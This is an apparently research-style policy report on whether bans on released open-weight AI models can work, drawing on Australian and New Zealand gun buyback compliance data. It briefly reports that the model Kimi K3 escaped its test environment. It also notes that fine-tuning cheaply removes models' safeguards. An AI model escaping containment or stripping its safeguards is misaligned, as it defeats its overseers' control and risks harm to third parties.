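# Can restrictions on already released open-weight AI models achieve meaningful compliance? Evidence from firearm bans and other restrictions after distribution

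## What restricting a released model means, and how compliance is measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on suitable hardware and alter it. A retroactive restriction is a rule that limits keeping, passing on or using something people already acquired lawfully. Governments have imposed such restrictions on firearms several times since the 1990s, often with a buyback, in which the state pays owners to hand items in, and an amnesty, a period in which owners can comply without risking prosecution. In 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies were already using. The firearm programmes are the closest available evidence of how such rules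 work in practice, although model weights, unlike firearms, can be copied for free.

### Weights, copies and control

Large models take a great deal of computing power to train but almost none to copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are the component a user needs to repurpose a model. Traditional open source requires more, including the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch, and many releases that developers call open omit both. The omission changes little for a regulator, since a person with the weights alone can run and modify the model.

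A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

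No developer can do the same with published weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. A government with authority over Moonshot could have dealt with one company during those eleven days, but after the release it would have had to deal with everyone who had taken a copy. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards at small cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data.

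Most people get weights from a hosting platform. The largest, Hugging Face, has more than two million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Others never download the weights and instead pay an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Whether users can run a model themselves depends on its size. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

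Users also change what they download. A derivative model is made by further training, merging or compressing another model's weights, and is often released under a new name. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, by the end of 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the uploader with the most downloads in the data of Longpre and colleagues was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of the total. This account repackages other developers' models for use on personal computers. A ban on a named model would miss much of this downloading unless its drafters also specified how much alteration makes a copy a different model.

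### How widely people download and use them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest recent count, covering about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times in total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the totals were 97 million for Chinese models and 177 million for American ones. Qwen accounts for most of the change, with 942 million downloads. In February 2026, users downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined figure for the next eight large developers. The release of a new Qwen series that month may have inflated the gap.

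Lambert and Brand attribute about three quarters of downloads to models with fewer than ten billion parameters (individual weights). A good personal computer can generally run a model of this size, particularly after compression. The most capable models are far larger. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters.

Chinese models also lead on other measures. They were the base for 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many inference providers, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by the leading open models in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that rely on a single model family to Chinese models. Qwen alone accounts for nearly half,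 while OpenAI's open-weight model appears in 0.7% of such papers.

There is less evidence on companies. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots, Luong reports, and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has estimated that 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. That is one investor's rough estimate and therefore weak evidence, though Luong also describes adoption by US companies as widespread. The models' quality is part of their appeal. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin.

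### Four things a rule can target

"Banning" a released model can refer to several different prohibitions. An Atlantic Council commentary on the American proposals raises questions about how a ban would treat a US company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that a US startup has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. The answers depend on which activity the rule forbids.

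A ban on possessing a copy of the model is the restriction most similar to a firearm ban. It would apply to everyone who has the file, including people who downloaded it and forgot about it and companies that run the model on their own servers only for their own staff. An authority would have almost no way to identify these holders.

A rule against passing on copies of a model applies mainly to hosting platforms. Their listings are public, so anyone can check whether a model's page is still there. The rule is harder to enforce against private transfers between individuals and against platforms abroad, such as ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face.

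Inference providers and cloud companies that run models for others are businesses with registered offices, customers and invoices, so a government can contact them. A rule against providing this service for a particular model leaves existing copies in place, but it removes the easiest way to use a model too large for the user's own machine.

The narrowest kind of restriction covers use in a product or a public agency. The government can enforce it through contracts, procurement rules and the supervision of regulated industries, without policing what people keep at home. Much of what US officials floated in 2026 was of this type. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from financial regulators. It also lists a national emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions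 that involve Chinese models, which would presumably affect paid services more than free downloads.

A company can comply with some of these rules while breaking others. For example, an inference provider that stops selling access to a model but keeps the weights on a disk follows a rule against running the model for others but breaks a rule against possessing it.

### The compliance rate and its divisor

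For firearms, the usual measure is the compliance rate, which is the number of items that owners surrendered, registered, modified or removed, divided by the estimated stock (the estimated number of items the rule covers). Officials usually know the first number well, because they issue a receipt or a payment for each item, but the stock is often guesswork. Where owners never had to register their guns, analysts have to estimate the stock from import records, sales and surveys, and some estimates can be several times higher than others.

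Suppose a government bans a type of rifle and owners hand in 40,000. The table shows the compliance rate under three estimates of how many of these rifles existed.

| Estimated stock | Surrendered | Compliance rate | Still in private hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 80% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% | 60,000 |
| 200,000 | 40,000 | 20% | 160,000 |

Owners' behaviour is the same in every row. If the true stock is twice the official estimate, the true rate is half the official rate, so a minister using the low estimate can claim success while a critic using the high one calls the same result a failure. The number of rifles that remain, shown in the last column, matters at least as much as the rate, because any harm will come from those rifles. The numerator is also ambiguous, because some laws allow grandfathering, under which existing owners may keep a banned item, usually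 if they register it. A registered rifle then counts as compliance even though it is still in the owner's house.

The stock is harder to estimate for AI models. Download counts do not measure it, as Lambert and Brand make clear. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests the model file, so automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the count. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, fetches a small model called OPT-125M in its automatic tests, although hardly anybody otherwise uses that model, as Longpre and colleagues note. The count also misses copies. A company may download a model once and copy it to all its servers, a cloud provider may keep its own stored version for customers, and downloads from ModelScope do not appear in the Hugging Face figures.

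So nobody knows how much the 942 million downloads of Qwen models differ from the number of copies or the number of users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues remove some of the noise by counting one download per user per day and leaving out models more than a year old. They find that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share at about 56% for March 2026. The later date explains part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from what each team counted. *The ATOM Report* covers only prominent language models from known organisations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes image and speech models and credits a repackaged copy to whoever uploaded it, so more than half of its total goes to unaffiliated users and international online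 groups.

Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a guide to trends because the other usage data they found show similar trends. That seems fair, and it is enough for ranking countries or developers, but a compliance rate needs an absolute number, which similar trends can't establish. The data on derivatives also have gaps. *The ATOM Report* identifies derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model, but the platform's data often lack this and other details, which Longpre and colleagues had to pay trained annotators to record.

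Compliance is much easier to measure when a rule targets organisations. A government can list its own agencies, and it can make a reasonable list of the hosting platforms and large cloud companies within its jurisdiction. It can then measure compliance as the share of listed organisations that follow the rule, for example nine out of ten providers withdrawing a model. That figure would still leave out displacement, the move of banned activity to places, sellers or products the rule does not cover.

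### Three standards of meaningful compliance

The strictest standard is that no usable copies remain. The word "ban" suggests this standard, though firearm programmes rarely aim for it. For some dangers it may be the only standard that matters, because if one person with one copy could cause a catastrophe, 99% compliance could still leave a serious risk.

A more modest standard is that lawful and commercial use falls sharply, as companies drop the model from their products, researchers switch to another, and the large platforms stop carrying it. Existing data can show this reasonably well, since OpenRouter traffic, public listings and published papers all record mostly open and lawful use. Each source has gaps (Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its users and selection of models are not representative enough), but a steep fall in all of them at once would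 be strong evidence of a real decline. There is no agreed threshold for "sharply", but a fall of half would be a poor result if most users had moved to a lightly altered derivative.

The remaining standard is met if misuse takes more time, money or skill than before, or becomes easier to detect, even though many copies may survive. For guns, street prices and the weapons that police recover at crime scenes give some indication of this. No comparable data series exists for models, so an authority would have to infer the effect from the price of computing power, the availability of altered copies and known cases of misuse.

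A rule could meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it could remove a model from the lawful market without reducing misuse, and much of the disagreement about released models is over whether that would happen.

### The dispute over the firearm comparison

The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers in the United States, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes this objection and replies that opponents of gun control have long argued that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. He writes that governments banned guns anyway and public safety improved greatly. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material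 without expecting every offender to obey.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, adds that to use a forbidden model, a person would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers belonging to a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach those companies. The model would survive underground, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. He calls a general prohibition of open-weight models a terrible idea and wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment.

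Peng's objection assumes that people who ignore the law will still find copies easily and can run them without help from any company subject to the law. It also assumes that the danger comes from deliberate wrongdoers, so restricting everyone else burdens them without improving safety. MacCarthy disputes the last assumption, arguing that ordinary use of AI models also carries risks. He mentions that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not intrude on any third party's system. If a careful company can accidentally cause harm with an unsafe model, a rule that only law-abiding people follow still prevents some of that harm.

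MacCarthy's reply works only if would-be offenders depend on large, visible intermediaries. That is plausible for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which few individuals can run at home, but much less so for the small models that make up three quarters of downloads. It also does not cover anyone who saved a copy before the ban. He concedes that the real obstacle is offshore facilities and users outside US jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers. His argument therefore also depends on China agreeing to help suppress models its own companies have released.

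His firearms argument depends on a factual claim about what happened after governments banned guns that people already owned, but he doesn't name a particular ban. Evidence that owners gave up a large share of these guns would support the claim, and so would evidence that crime and deaths fell even though many owners kept theirs. The second kind of evidence bears only on the misuse standard, which a country could meet with a mediocre compliance rate.

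## Australia's compulsory gun buyback of 1996 and 1997

On April 28, 1996, a gunman with a semi-automatic rifle killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic long guns and to buy back the ones people already owned. Conditions for compliance were unusually good. Every jurisdiction took part, most of the public strongly favoured the new laws, owners received the market price, and Australia has no land border across which people could bring in replacements. Even so, published estimates of the compliance rate range from about 20% to 80%.

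### What the law required

The ban covered self-loading rifles, which load the next round automatically after each shot, and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. Ministers divided these weapons into two licence categories, as the Australian National Audit Office explains in *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Category C contained low-powered self-loading rifles with magazines of up to ten rounds and shotguns holding up to five. Farmers and others who needed one for work could still get a licence. Category D contained military-style rifles, other powerful self-loading rifles and guns with larger magazines, which only official users such as the police could keep. Bolt-action rifles and double-barrelled shotguns remained legal for licensed owners. Handguns were already tightly controlled.

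*The main reforms*, a book chapter on the new laws, lists import, manufacture, sale, transfer, possession and use among the banned activities. Because possession was banned, an owner who did nothing became an offender once the amnesty ended. In most states the amnesty and buyback ran from October 1, 1996 to September 30, 1997. Owners could also hand in unregistered guns of still-legal types without risking prosecution, but they were not paid for them.

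Officials drew up a national price list so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. It gave March 1996 values for about 340 new and used weapons, based on magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and talks with retailers. In a survey by the Sporting Shooters' Association, about two thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received. To pay for the programme, the federal government raised the Medicare levy, an income tax that funds public health insurance, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. It expected the increase to raise about A$500 million.

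The price list did not cover weapons that were illegal before 1996, and officials had not expected anyone to bring them in. Owners arrived with machine guns, grenade launchers and large quantities of spare parts. A federal office told the states it would reimburse them for all prohibited firearms, although the law did not allow this. The Northern Territory then paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. One Tasmanian dealer received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on items the law did not cover, and Parliament had to pass a second act to authorise the spending.

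The same agreement changed the rules for guns that remained legal. Every state and territory now had to license owners and register all firearms. Applicants had to show a genuine reason for owning a gun, wait 28 days and, if they were new to shooting, take a safety course. Sales had to go through licensed dealers, and the federal government stopped imports of the banned types. Someone who kept a banned rifle could no longer register it or sell it lawfully, nor could anyone who inherited it.

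### Guns collected and cost

Owners handed in 643,726 prohibited firearms, according to Reuter and Mouzos in *Australia*, a book chapter that assesses the programme with data up to 2001. The Australian National Audit Office put compensation to owners at about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 per gun. Adding A$57 million paid to the states for administration and A$4 million for a public education campaign brings the total to about A$570 per gun. This excludes 480 dealers' claims for lost business, which officials had not yet valued. Reuter and Mouzos give a rounder figure of A$320 million, or A$500 per gun. They also reproduce a later federal tally whose printed total is A$359.6 million, although its state amounts add up to only A$324.6 million.

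### Why the compliance rate runs from 20% to 80%

The 20% figure is a share of all guns, including those that remained legal. Reuter and Mouzos started from a survey by the polling company Newspoll, which implied that Australians owned about 2.5 million guns after the buyback. Adding back the guns collected gives roughly 3.2 million in 1996, so the programme removed about a fifth of them. This is a useful measure of how far gun ownership fell, but it is not a compliance rate, because the law did not require owners to give up most of their guns.

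Swearer (2020), in *Don't Count on American Compliance With Gun Confiscation*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, writes that several reports, which she does not name, put the share of banned guns collected at about 20%. If that were right, Australians would have owned about 3.2 million banned guns, as many as Reuter and Mouzos estimate for all guns in the country. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the share of all guns collected for the share of banned guns collected.

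Reuter and Mouzos report national estimates of compliance for banned guns alone that range from 40% to 80%, and attribute the range to different beliefs about how many banned guns existed. Several states had no gun register before 1996, and the states' guesses added up to about 1.5 million banned guns, which gives a compliance rate of 43%. A rate of 80% implies that there were about 800,000. The federal Attorney-General's Department thought the available figures were too unreliable to set a target, and the Australian National Audit Office complained that without one it was difficult to judge whether the programme had worked.

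Victoria had a register, with 220,000 guns of the newly banned types on it. Owners there surrendered about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of these had never been registered. Owners therefore surrendered about 168,000 of the 220,000 registered guns, or 76%, though Reuter and Mouzos write "about 70 percent". They add that some of the remaining owners may have been farmers who could lawfully keep a Category C gun. In that case, the true compliance rate was higher.

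Estimates for other states rest on weaker evidence. Tasmania's police believed that owners there had handed in 90% of banned guns. Gun Control Australia, a campaign group, suggested that owners may have handed in only 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was stronger. Applying these rates and Victoria's 76% to the guns collected in the four states gives a combined rate of about 60%.

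A telephone survey in mid-1997 found that about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the programme started and that 27% of them still had one. About 190,000 more guns were handed in after the survey, so the final share of owners who complied was probably above 73%. The true share could be lower, though, because people who have kept an illegal gun have an obvious reason not to tell an interviewer, and someone who gave up one gun may have owned others.

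| Rate | What it measures | Source of the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | All guns in Australia | Newspoll survey |
| 43% | Banned guns in Australia | State officials' guesses, added together |
| About 50% | Banned guns in New South Wales and Queensland | Gun Control Australia |
| 70–76% | Registered banned guns in Victoria | State register |
| 73% | Owners with no banned gun left, before the programme ended | Telephone survey |
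| 90% | Banned guns in Tasmania | State police |

The Victorian figure is the best supported, because it compares surrendered guns with a list that existed before the ban. It probably overstates national compliance, since owners whose guns are on a police register have more reason to comply than owners whose guns are not. A national compliance rate between 60% and 75% fits most of the evidence, though a rate nearer 50% is possible.

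### The guns that owners kept

Official estimates of how many illegal guns remain are also rough. Evidence to a Parliament of Australia inquiry suggested that counting them was close to impossible. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Illicit Firearms in Australia* (2020) uses data up to 2016 to give what it calls a conservative estimate of 250,000 long guns and 10,000 handguns. It also applies a United Nations rule of thumb that the illegal market is 10% to 20% as large as the legal one, which gives 300,000 to 600,000 guns. The commission's later *Media statement* lowers the first estimate to 190,000 long guns and 10,000 handguns, partly because owners had handed in guns during amnesties.

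If all 250,000 illegal long guns were banned weapons left over from 1996, the compliance rate would have been about 72%. If 600,000 were left over, it would have been about 52%. The states' original guess of 1.5 million banned guns looks too high by comparison, because it would mean that owners kept about 860,000.

Some of the guns that owners kept reached criminals. Police forces send seized weapons to the commission, which tries to establish how each one left the legal market. Among long guns whose route it could identify between 2004 and mid-2016, 79.2% came from the "grey market", meaning guns that owners should have registered or surrendered after 1996, and 9.2% were stolen. The sample is not random, since police choose which guns to send, and it includes ordinary rifles that nobody registered as well as banned ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that owners who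 ignored the 1996 rules became a major source of illegal long guns. According to The Canberra Times' *Police refuse to speculate on number of illegal firearms*, an official review concluded that the shotgun used in the 2014 Sydney café siege was most likely a grey-market gun.

In the commission's view, most people who kept a gun had no violent purpose, and the danger came when someone stole it. Owners could not report the theft without admitting an offence, and some told police only about the registered guns they had lost. This makes one of the programme's apparent successes harder to interpret. In South Australia, reported thefts of Category D weapons fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than ten two years later. There were certainly fewer of these weapons to steal, and new storage rules required locked steel or hardwood containers. But Reuter and Mouzos warn that owners may also have stopped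 reporting thefts.

Gaps between state laws also fed the illegal market. Queensland let owners take "inoperable" guns off its register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and buyers reassembled them in other states. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimates that more than 5,000 handguns became illegal weapons through such loopholes. Queensland's was the most significant and was closed in 2000.

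Police in New South Wales collected black-market prices for five gun models, and four of the models cost at least four times their shop price. This suggests that guns were hard to buy illegally. However, nobody had comparable prices from before the ban, so the figures cannot show whether the ban raised black-market prices.

Possession of a prohibited firearm in New South Wales carried up to 14 years in prison, but courts treated lesser offences lightly. Of 284 people whose main offence was possessing a firearm without a licence, 11 went to prison, and most received only a fine, averaging A$439. A specialised anti-trafficking unit seized 216 guns and arrested 28 people in its first 18 months.

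The states relied more on repeated amnesties. During four months in 2001, owners in New South Wales surrendered 5,772 guns without payment and registered another 72,000. Most of these owners evidently wanted to keep their guns and were willing to register them if they could avoid punishment. The surrendered guns amounted to less than 4% of the number the state had bought in 1996–97, though many willing sellers had already sold theirs by 2001. A National Handgun Buyback followed in 2003. The Attorney-General's Department later told the Senate that it could not yet give a final cost because it was still assessing the states' expenses and claims from unviable businesses.

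The commission also believes that many licensed owners spent their compensation on new legal guns, which did not include the banned semi-automatic types. Australians imported more than 1.16 million firearms between the start of the buyback and 2015. The programme changed the kind of gun that Australians owned more than it reduced the number.

### Low-risk guns and the effect on deaths

Reuter and Mouzos subtitle their chapter on the programme "a massive buyback of low-risk guns". They reason that a buyback can reduce violence only if someone would otherwise have used the guns violently. Killers used the newly banned types in only 16% of homicides between mid-1992 and mid-1999, or 10% excluding Port Arthur. Even if the ban had prevented half of these killings, the homicide rate would have fallen by about 5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. In Victoria, the only state with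 a breakdown by gun type, nearly half the surrendered guns were small-calibre rimfire rifles and almost all the rest were shotguns.

The people who complied were also mostly low-risk. Of 117 firearm homicides in the two years from July 1997, only 11 involved a licensed owner using a registered gun. High compliance among lawful owners therefore did not address most ordinary firearm homicides.

Reuter and Mouzos compared deaths and crime before and after the ban. Total homicides kept falling at about the same pace as before. The share involving a firearm fell sharply after 1996, but it had been declining since 1980. Gun suicides also fell, continuing an older decline, but the total suicide rate did not. They conclude that the ban may have reduced homicides modestly, and that with five years of data nobody could rule out a 10% reduction.

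The existing decline is the main obstacle to crediting the ban. To help address this, Reuter and Mouzos compare Australia with New Zealand, a similar country that had not adopted the 1996 measures. Total homicides did not fall there, which they count as slight evidence in favour of the Australian law. However, the share of New Zealand homicides committed with a gun also fell significantly, so part of the Australian shift away from guns might have happened anyway.

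The share of Australian firearm homicides committed with handguns rose from less than a sixth in 1992–93 to half in 2000–01. This is weak evidence that some killers switched to handguns because long guns had become scarcer, since the share would also have risen if long-gun killings had declined while handgun killings stayed level.

The law was a response to mass shootings, and the record on those looks better. Excluding Port Arthur, Australia had at least one mass shooting in four of the six years before that massacre and none in the five years after it. In a comment printed with the chapter, Anne Piehl calculates a 13.5% chance of five years without a mass shooting even if nothing had changed. Her arithmetic is wrong. If mass shootings occur in two years out of three, the chance is about 0.4%, and 13.5% would be roughly right only if they occurred in one year out of three. The result depends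 heavily on the assumed earlier rate, which is based on only six years.

Britain provides evidence on higher-risk guns. After a gunman killed 16 children and a teacher at Dunblane in 1996, the government banned almost all handguns, which were used in most British gun crime other than airgun offences. In another comment on the chapter, Jim Leitzel reports that police believed nearly every licensed owner had complied, although owners handed in 162,353 handguns, 81% of the official estimate of 200,000. The estimate was too high because it included guns that people had permission to buy but had never bought, and some they had since sold abroad or destroyed.

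Recorded handgun crimes in England and Wales fell from 3,347 in 1996 to 2,636 in 1997–98, then rose to 4,019 in 2000–01. A change in counting rules in 1998 accounts for some of the rise. Nearly all licensed owners complied with the ban, and it covered the type of weapon used in these crimes. Handgun crime still did not fall for long, presumably because most offenders got their guns from other sources.

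Death statistics cannot show how many Australians complied. Deaths could have fallen because of licensing, storage rules or a trend that began years earlier. Even perfect compliance might not have reduced deaths if the surrendered guns would never have been used to kill anyone.

### The buyback after the Bondi Beach attack

In December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father legally owned six guns. The federal government responded with a new national buyback that, unlike the 1996 programme, limits how many guns a person may own. In New South Wales, most licence holders may keep four guns, while farmers and sporting shooters may keep ten (The Queenslander, *Buyback bookings*, 2026). The state and federal governments split the cost.

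The new buyback lacks the unanimous state and territory support of the 1996 one. By December 1, 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The other states and territories had set up similar schemes of their own or ruled out a buyback.

New South Wales now has a register of more than a million guns, so its officials can contact affected owners directly. They expect up to 274,000 surrenders. In the first month, from November 2, owners handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 4% of the expected maximum. It is too early to attribute this to resistance, because only six police stations were accepting guns in November. The scheme also opened before the government had settled who could keep extra guns, as Crosby (2026) reports in *Gun buyback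 starts before rules are set*. Payments are capped at A$1,000 until early 2027, when a second phase will offer up to A$10,000 for more valuable firearms, so some owners have reason to wait.

The debate over low-risk guns has already resumed. According to *None of them* (Perez, 2026), the state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, said in November that she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. She supports the scheme because fewer guns in the community means fewer that could fall into the wrong hands. Reuter and Mouzos found that thieves took about one Australian gun in a thousand each year in the late 1990s. At that rate, removing all 274,000 guns would prevent the theft of roughly 270 guns a year.

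## New Zealand's ban and buyback of 2019

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Less than four weeks later, Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms with almost unanimous support, and police ran a buyback from June 20 to December 20. Police took advice from Australian officials and followed much of Australia's 1996 scheme, but they knew even less than the Australians had about the guns they had to collect, because New Zealand had no register for most guns. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), two thirds of the entries in an old paper register contained errors by 1973, and officials decided that maintaining it was not worth the cost. After 1983, owners needed a licence but did not have to register ordinary rifles and shotguns. In 2019 police therefore had a list of people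 who might own a banned gun, but had records of only about 15,000 of the banned guns.

### Surrender, modification and exemption

The *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Act 2019* prohibits semi-automatic firearms except pistols, small-calibre rimfire rifles that hold up to ten rounds, and shotguns with a fixed tubular magazine that holds up to five. It also prohibits large magazines, some pump-action shotguns and the parts of prohibited guns. Large magazines were unregulated before the ban, even though attaching one could turn an ordinary semi-automatic into a military-style firearm.

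Possessing or supplying a prohibited firearm, or converting a legal gun into one, now carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is two years for a prohibited magazine or part and seven for carrying a prohibited gun in public without a lawful purpose. An amnesty protected existing owners until the buyback ended.

Most owners who complied surrendered their guns. Police published a price list based on market values from just before the attack and paid 95%, 70% or 25% of the listed price, depending on the gun's condition. They paid only licence holders, but other people could generally hand in guns without being prosecuted. Police held 605 collection events, and 43 dealers also took in guns. Newstalk ZB's *auditor general to assess effectiveness of gun buyback scheme* reported that close to 20,000 firearms had been collected by the halfway point, so about two thirds of the final number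 came in later. The slow first month of the 2026 buyback in New South Wales is therefore weak evidence of how many guns it will collect.

From mid-September, owners could instead pay a gunsmith to alter a gun permanently to meet the new rules, for example by reducing the number of rounds it could fire. Police contributed up to NZ$300. By December 21, gunsmiths had modified 2,717 guns, less than 5% of the eventual total, and another 1,208 applications were still open in February 2020. The Office of the Auditor-General thought that police could have introduced this option sooner. The delay was partly because nobody regulated gunsmiths, so police had to vet them first.

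A small group, including professional pest controllers, collectors and museums, could apply to keep banned guns. Collectors had to remove a vital part and store it at a separate address. Police had received 1,750 applications by February 2020.

### A compliance rate between 26% and 112%

By February 13, 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 newly prohibited firearms. Police estimates of the original stock ranged from 54,910 to 240,000. The lowest estimate gives a compliance rate of 112% and the highest gives 26%, an even wider range than Australia's.

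| Guns counted | Estimated stock | Collected or modified | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banned guns, low estimate of March 2019 | 54,910 | 61,332 | 112% |
| All banned guns, high estimate of March 2019 | 172,525 | 61,332 | 36% |
| All banned guns, high estimate of April 2019 | 240,000 | 61,332 | 26% |
| Recorded military-style semi-automatics | 15,037 | 10,009 | 67% |

A rate above 100% is impossible, so the lowest estimate must be wrong. The highest, from April, also looks doubtful because it applies 20% to all 1.2 million guns, including the shotguns. In March, police had assumed that the ban would cover at most 20% of the country's rifles and 2% of its shotguns, and in June the accounting firm KPMG returned to the 2% assumption for shotguns. On the police's own assumptions, 36% is a more reasonable lower limit than 26%.

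Even that limit is based on little more than police knowledge and conversations with retailers. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, a consultancy that reviewed the estimates for police, had moderate confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the share that the ban covered. It thought better data would not help much, because import categories did not match the legal definitions and owners could easily change a gun's legal status by swapping parts. The Office of the Auditor-General declined to give an overall compliance rate.

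ACT party leader David Seymour argued in Scoop's *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish* that the programme had failed, comparing the 61,332 guns with "a possible 240,000". His figures are accurate, but he used only the highest estimate for comparison.

The evidence is much firmer for the military-style guns on record. Owners surrendered 67% of them, compared with 76% of registered guns in Victoria. Another 4,211 were going through dealer claims, valuations or applications to keep them, which left 817, or 5%, for police to trace. Some of these were awaiting modification, and others may have been errors in the records. Police had counted as few as 13,175 military-style guns on record at other times, and some owners complained that officers had asked for guns they had already handed in.

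Records helped police enforce the ban as well as measure compliance, because police could telephone every licence holder approved to own a military-style gun. These owners had also passed an extra approval process, so their compliance rate, like Victoria's, probably overstates compliance among other owners.

A comparison of recorded and unrecorded guns suggests that a register is useful, although Scoop's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, a statement by opponents of registration, treats the 817 recorded but untraced guns as proof that it wastes money. Roughly 51,000 of the guns that police collected or gunsmiths modified had no record. If the high estimate of March 2019 was right, owners still had more than 100,000 other unrecorded guns, and police did not know who those owners were.

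### Why administration cost nearly twice the budget

Police had paid NZ$102 million in compensation by the end of the buyback and expected the total to reach about NZ$120 million, below the NZ$150 million budget. They had budgeted NZ$18 million for administration but later expected to spend up to NZ$35 million. Compensation and administration together come to about NZ$2,500 per gun, although some of the compensation was for magazines and parts.

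Administration alone cost about NZ$570 per gun, compared with about A$95 in Australia in 1996–97, including the public education campaign. Two decades of inflation explain only part of the difference. New Zealand's police had budgeted by scaling Australia's costs to New Zealand's population, before they knew what the technology would cost. This method works badly for fixed costs, which a small country has to pay in full. By the end of 2019, police had spent NZ$9.4 million on computing and NZ$7.5 million on consultants and other professional services, together nearly two thirds of administrative spending by then. A typical collection event also needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors.

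The true cost was higher, because police did not record the hours of ordinary officers who worked on the buyback part-time. The Office of the Auditor-General found no wasteful spending, but said it could not judge value for money without knowing how many banned guns remained.

The state accident insurer, ACC, agreed to contribute up to NZ$40 million because it expected to save on injury claims. Its actuaries forecast savings of NZ$70.5 million over 20 years, or NZ$1.76 for each dollar it contributed. The auditors considered the assumptions reasonable but highly dependent on judgement.

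### The leak of owners' records

On December 2, 2019, less than three weeks before the deadline, an outside contractor changed the buyback's computer system without police approval. The change gave some dealers potential access to gun owners' records. Police said one user opened 436 records, 34 of them in enough detail to show information such as bank account and firearms licence numbers. Police shut the system down and did not restore public access, so owners who had not yet registered their guns for collection had to give the details to police staff.

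The Office of the Auditor-General accepted that the leak might have damaged public confidence but noted that people kept coming to collection events. Their attendance does not show how many owners stayed away because of the leak, since a rush before the deadline could easily have hidden a fall in participation. The police surveyed participants only once, in September, before the leak. The survey covered people who had already come to hand something in, and 93% described their experience as positive.

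The leak also strengthened a long-standing objection to gun registration, that burglars could use stolen records to find guns. The NZ Herald reports that Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for firearms law since 2023, has raised this concern. Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An "Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*, another statement by critics, notes that police recorded 492 privacy breaches in the year to July 2024, up from 281 a year earlier, and attributes many of them to the new register.

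### Gun crime and later seizures

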